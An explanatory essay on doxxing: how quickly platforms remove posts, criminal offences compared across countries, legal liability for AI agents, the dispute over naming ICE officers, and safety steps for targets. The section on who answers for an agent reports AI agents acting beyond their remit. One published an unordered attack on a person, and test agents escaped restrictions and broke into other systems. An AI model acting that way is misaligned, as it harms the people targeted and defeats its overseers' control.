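Published statistics provide little information about what happens after a dossier is used. X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* for late 2023 defines "targeted harassment" as repeated malicious posts or mentions aimed at someone, which X handles under its abuse policy. X has a separate rule for private information, so a doxxing campaign could fall under either. No large platform seems to publish how long a home address typically stays online before removal.

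Removing a post quickly prevents far more views than removing it late. If a post gets half of its remaining views every six hours, removing it after one hour prevents 89% of the views. Removing it after a day prevents 6%, and after two days 0.4%. The six-hour figure is a guess, and even with quick removal, a single hostile reader can copy the post first.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act sets no such deadline for removing a person's address.

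On sites built for harassment, the owners and users want the material to stay up. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from most claims over what their users post. Pressure therefore falls on the companies that keep such sites online. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, dropped Kiwi Farms in 2022, but the forum came back online using other suppliers. In 2025, Kiwi Farms and the imageboard 4chan sued Ofcom, the British regulator, arguing that it couldn't enforce the UK's Online Safety Act against American sites.

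If a site won't remove a page, a search engine can still stop listing it. Google accepts requests to remove personal details from its results, subject to conditions, as Decrypted Tech's *Google says they will fight doxxing with some conditions of course* reports. Google weighs each request against the page's public value and is less likely to remove a news article or an official record. In Europe, people can also use the right to ask search engines to delist results about them, which the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised in 2014.

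Delisting helps most against people who search for Marta's name and give up when they find nothing. But an agent might use another search engine or reach the page through a link. A copy at a new web address needs a new delisting request.

### What prosecutors must prove

The main offences differ in how much they depend on the doxxer's intentions.

| Offence | What the person must do | What else prosecutors must prove | Usual maximum |
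|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking (U.S. federal law) | Commit two or more connected acts that cause, or could be expected to cause, serious fear or distress | Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate | 5 years |
| Electronic harassment (California) | Distribute identifying details without consent, in a way likely to lead others to harass the target | Intent to cause fear, and the aim of bringing about that harassment imminently | 1 year |
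| Doxxing (Australia, 2024) | Publish someone's personal data online | Reasonable people would find the way it was done menacing or harassing | 6 years |
| Stalking causing fear or serious distress (England and Wales) | Harass someone repeatedly, so that they fear violence or their daily life suffers | The stalker knew, or should have known, the effect | 10 years |
| Blackmail (England and Wales) | Make an unwarranted demand with menaces | An aim of gaining money or property, or causing its loss | 14 years |
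| Extortion by threat to reputation (U.S. federal law) | Send the threat across state or national borders | Intent to extort money or another "thing of value" | 2 years |

Australia's offence is the easiest of these to apply to a dossier. It covers data, secret or not, that let someone identify, contact or locate a person, including a workplace or place of worship. The maximum sentence rises to seven years if the doxxer targets people because of a characteristic such as race or religion. California's offence requires prosecutors to prove what the poster intended, and doxxers often don't write that down. Only 28% of the dox files that Snyder and colleagues labelled included a motive.

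None of the six offences bans compiling public facts by itself. American stalking law comes closest, because it mentions placing someone under surveillance with intent to harass or intimidate. But if Marta's former partner keeps the dossier on his computer, prosecutors may have little evidence of his intent besides the file, and Marta could have produced the same file to check her own exposure. English law lists monitoring someone's internet use as an example of stalking, but the serious offence in the table also requires an effect on the victim, and a dossier Marta doesn't know about hasn't yet frightened her.

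The legal position changes when he contacts her. Telling the bank about her debt might be lawful, and so might asking her for money, but threatening to tell the bank unless she pays is blackmail. If he demands that she come back to him, the English blackmail offence probably doesn't apply, because it covers only money and property. Laws against harassment or coercive control may still apply. American law is broader. In *United States v. Petrovic* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the extortion conviction of a man who had threatened to publish intimate material unless a woman continued their relationship. The judges accepted that a sexual relationship could be a "thing of value".

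In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors charging someone with making a threat of violence must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat. If someone posts a dossier with the comment "someone should visit her", a jury may be unsure whether the post contains a threat at all.

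Marta could also sue. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Anti Doxing Safety Guide* (2023) directs victims to a 2021 state law that lets them claim damages from a doxxer. They must show that the doxxer meant to stalk, harass or injure them and that the disclosure led to it. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy without proving damage. In both places victims must know whom to sue, so a method for tracing an agent's account, such as Chocron and colleagues', could matter as much as the legislation.

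### Who answers for an agent?

If an operator orders an agent to threaten someone, the law applies with little difficulty, because he has used a tool to make a threat, much as if he had typed it himself.

The attack on Shambaugh would be harder to prosecute, because if the operator really neither ordered nor foresaw it, intent to harass would be difficult to prove. A civil claim fits carelessness better, because a court could ask whether a reasonable person would have let the agent publish posts about people unsupervised. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and an accusation such as "gatekeeping" may count as opinion, which defamation law protects.

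A model provider faces the most legal risk when its own product publishes the statement. In 2026, a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The system had confused the publishers with disreputable companies and made connections found in none of the linked pages, according to Techdirt's *ai agents* page. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words. That reasoning could help the physiotherapist if a search product attributed Marta's debt to her.

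A Georgia court reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe the claim and never published it, and the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the product warned users about errors. The two rulings are compatible because Google showed its claims to the public and, according to the German court, didn't respond properly to a complaint, whereas only the journalist saw ChatGPT's claim.

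Both cases concern false statements. Defamation law may reach the false claims in a dossier, but it offers no remedy for a correct address.

A provider is further from the harm when someone else's agent runs on its model, so a victim would probably have to show that the provider ignored a specific warning or sold something unreasonably dangerous. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* discusses who is accountable for an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI was both the provider and the operator in that case, whereas Marta's former partner would be a separate operator with his own plans.

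Makers of agent tools may face more compensation claims under a new EU directive that treats software as a product. People can claim for certain harms caused by defects, including medically recognised psychological harm. Member states must apply the directive to products sold from 9 December 2026. It exempts free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, which could include many of the tools hobbyists build.

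*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering agents so that an authority can revoke their permission to act. Revocation would cancel every credential derived from the registration, including those of sub-agents, and other systems would refuse to deal with the affected agents. This could work for a government department's agents, which need credentials to do their jobs, but a harasser wouldn't register his agent, and it can read a running club's website without credentials.

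### The dispute over naming immigration officers

Strict doxxing laws can protect officials from scrutiny as well as from violence. In the United States, the debate has centred on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers, many of whom wear masks during arrests. Activists have tried to identify them and publish their names.

Those who call this doxxing point out that officers have families, and that someone who knows an officer's name can soon find their home address. The Minnesota shootings show how little information an attacker needs. Those who call it accountability reply that the officers use force on the public's behalf. Someone injured by an officer may need the officer's name to sue, and a reporter needs it to find out whether that officer has hurt others.

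Federal law makes it a crime to publish a federal officer's home address, personal phone number or similar details in order to threaten, intimidate or incite violence, but names are not among the protected details. A Senate bill introduced in June 2025, the Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, would make it a crime to publish an officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or an immigration operation. Supporters can argue that the intent requirement spares ordinary reporting, but critics can answer that officials may accuse any reporter of obstruction, and that an investigation could silence people even without a conviction.

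Agents make the distinction between names and addresses less useful. IcebergExplorer starts with a name and an employer, so publishing an officer's name may now come close to publishing the officer's address. This is the best new argument for the bill, but it applies equally to teachers, landlords and anyone else in the news, and a rule that followed it consistently would end most reporting about individuals. A visible badge number would be a partial compromise. Courts could identify an officer without strangers getting a name to search, but the public would have to trust the agency to connect complaints about the same officer.

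*ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) describes a leaked memo announcing ICE's "Doxing Mitigation Initiative", which uses AI from the company ZeroFox. ICE's parent department had signed a $15 million contract with the firm in July. Neither the memo nor the contract explains how the programme will work. One ICE official told Loftus, "It sounds like inside surveillance", and feared that the agency might use it to find whistleblowers. Protecting staff from doxxing requires monitoring what people publish about them, and that monitoring could also show who is leaking.

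### Should the law limit compiling itself?

Most of these laws apply only after someone has used a dossier. Paleka and colleagues warn about a lack of legal limits on profiling itself. 爱范儿 argues more specifically that the law should cover large-scale automated collection and analysis of public information.

The case for such limits is strongest against governments. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) cites legal scholarship which found that the high cost of human labour had limited how much a state could watch its public. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes an imagined crackdown in which American agencies identify protesters by matching their social media accounts against data bought from companies. Ball writes that such matching is already legal and that the technology exists. His scenario also includes infiltration by AI personas, but he claims only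 that an administration could try to defend this in court.

Legislators can regulate how personal data is collected. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the web. Data protection law also requires organisations to specify why they use personal data. Minssen explains in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents make that rule hard to follow because they pursue open-ended goals and devise their own workflows. An operator who asks for "anything interesting" about someone has barely specified a purpose. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has drafted privacy guidelines that cover agents. Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* that its committee planned to adopt them in November 2026.

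A numerical limit, such as a licence for anyone who profiles more than 100 private people a year, would restrict states, brokers and large extortion schemes while leaving most reporters alone. It would not protect Marta, whose former partner wants only one dossier. A ban on profiling even one private person without consent would cover him, but also a tenant who looks up a landlord. For single targets, punishing harmful use and enforcing existing stalking laws earlier is probably better.

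### The first days after a doxxing

Court cases take months, but a target has to act within hours. Barnett (2026), in *Doxxing Safety Part II*, recommends starting an incident log. Each entry records the site, the date and time, what happened, who seems responsible and who else is involved. The log can help the police, and can help prosecutors show the repeated acts that stalking laws require. A target is better off saving a copy of each post before reporting it, since a successful report removes the evidence.

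Barnett advises targets to share the work with people they trust. One person can keep the log while another watches the forums where attackers gather, using the Tor browser for privacy and never replying. A friend can also handle search alerts for the target's name, although posts by anonymous doxxers may not trigger them.

The next step is to secure accounts. The EFF guide recommends two-factor authentication, private settings, and temporarily closing an account if attackers are targeting it or using it as a source. It also suggests adding a PIN or password to bank and mobile phone accounts. Otherwise an attacker may persuade the phone company to transfer the number, then use it to get into other accounts. PEN America's *What To Do If You’ve Been Doxed Or Placed On A Watchlist* warns against clicking on unexpected password resets and suggests looking up strangers before answering them.

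Whether to call the police depends on the person. Barnett writes that calling makes matters worse for many people, but that warning the police early could stop armed officers from responding to a hoax call. The EFF guide also advises targets to get their information removed from data brokers and from sites that republish public records, though it describes broker removal as mainly preventive. It includes rest and help from friends in the response because people make safer decisions when they feel in control.

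The Oregon Department of Justice suggests that people whose attackers may turn up in person travel with a friend, vary their routes, tell someone when to expect them back, and ask the police for extra patrols. It also recommends talking to relatives about what they post. Marta would need to take a different tram, miss the Tuesday races for a while and call her sister about the photo.
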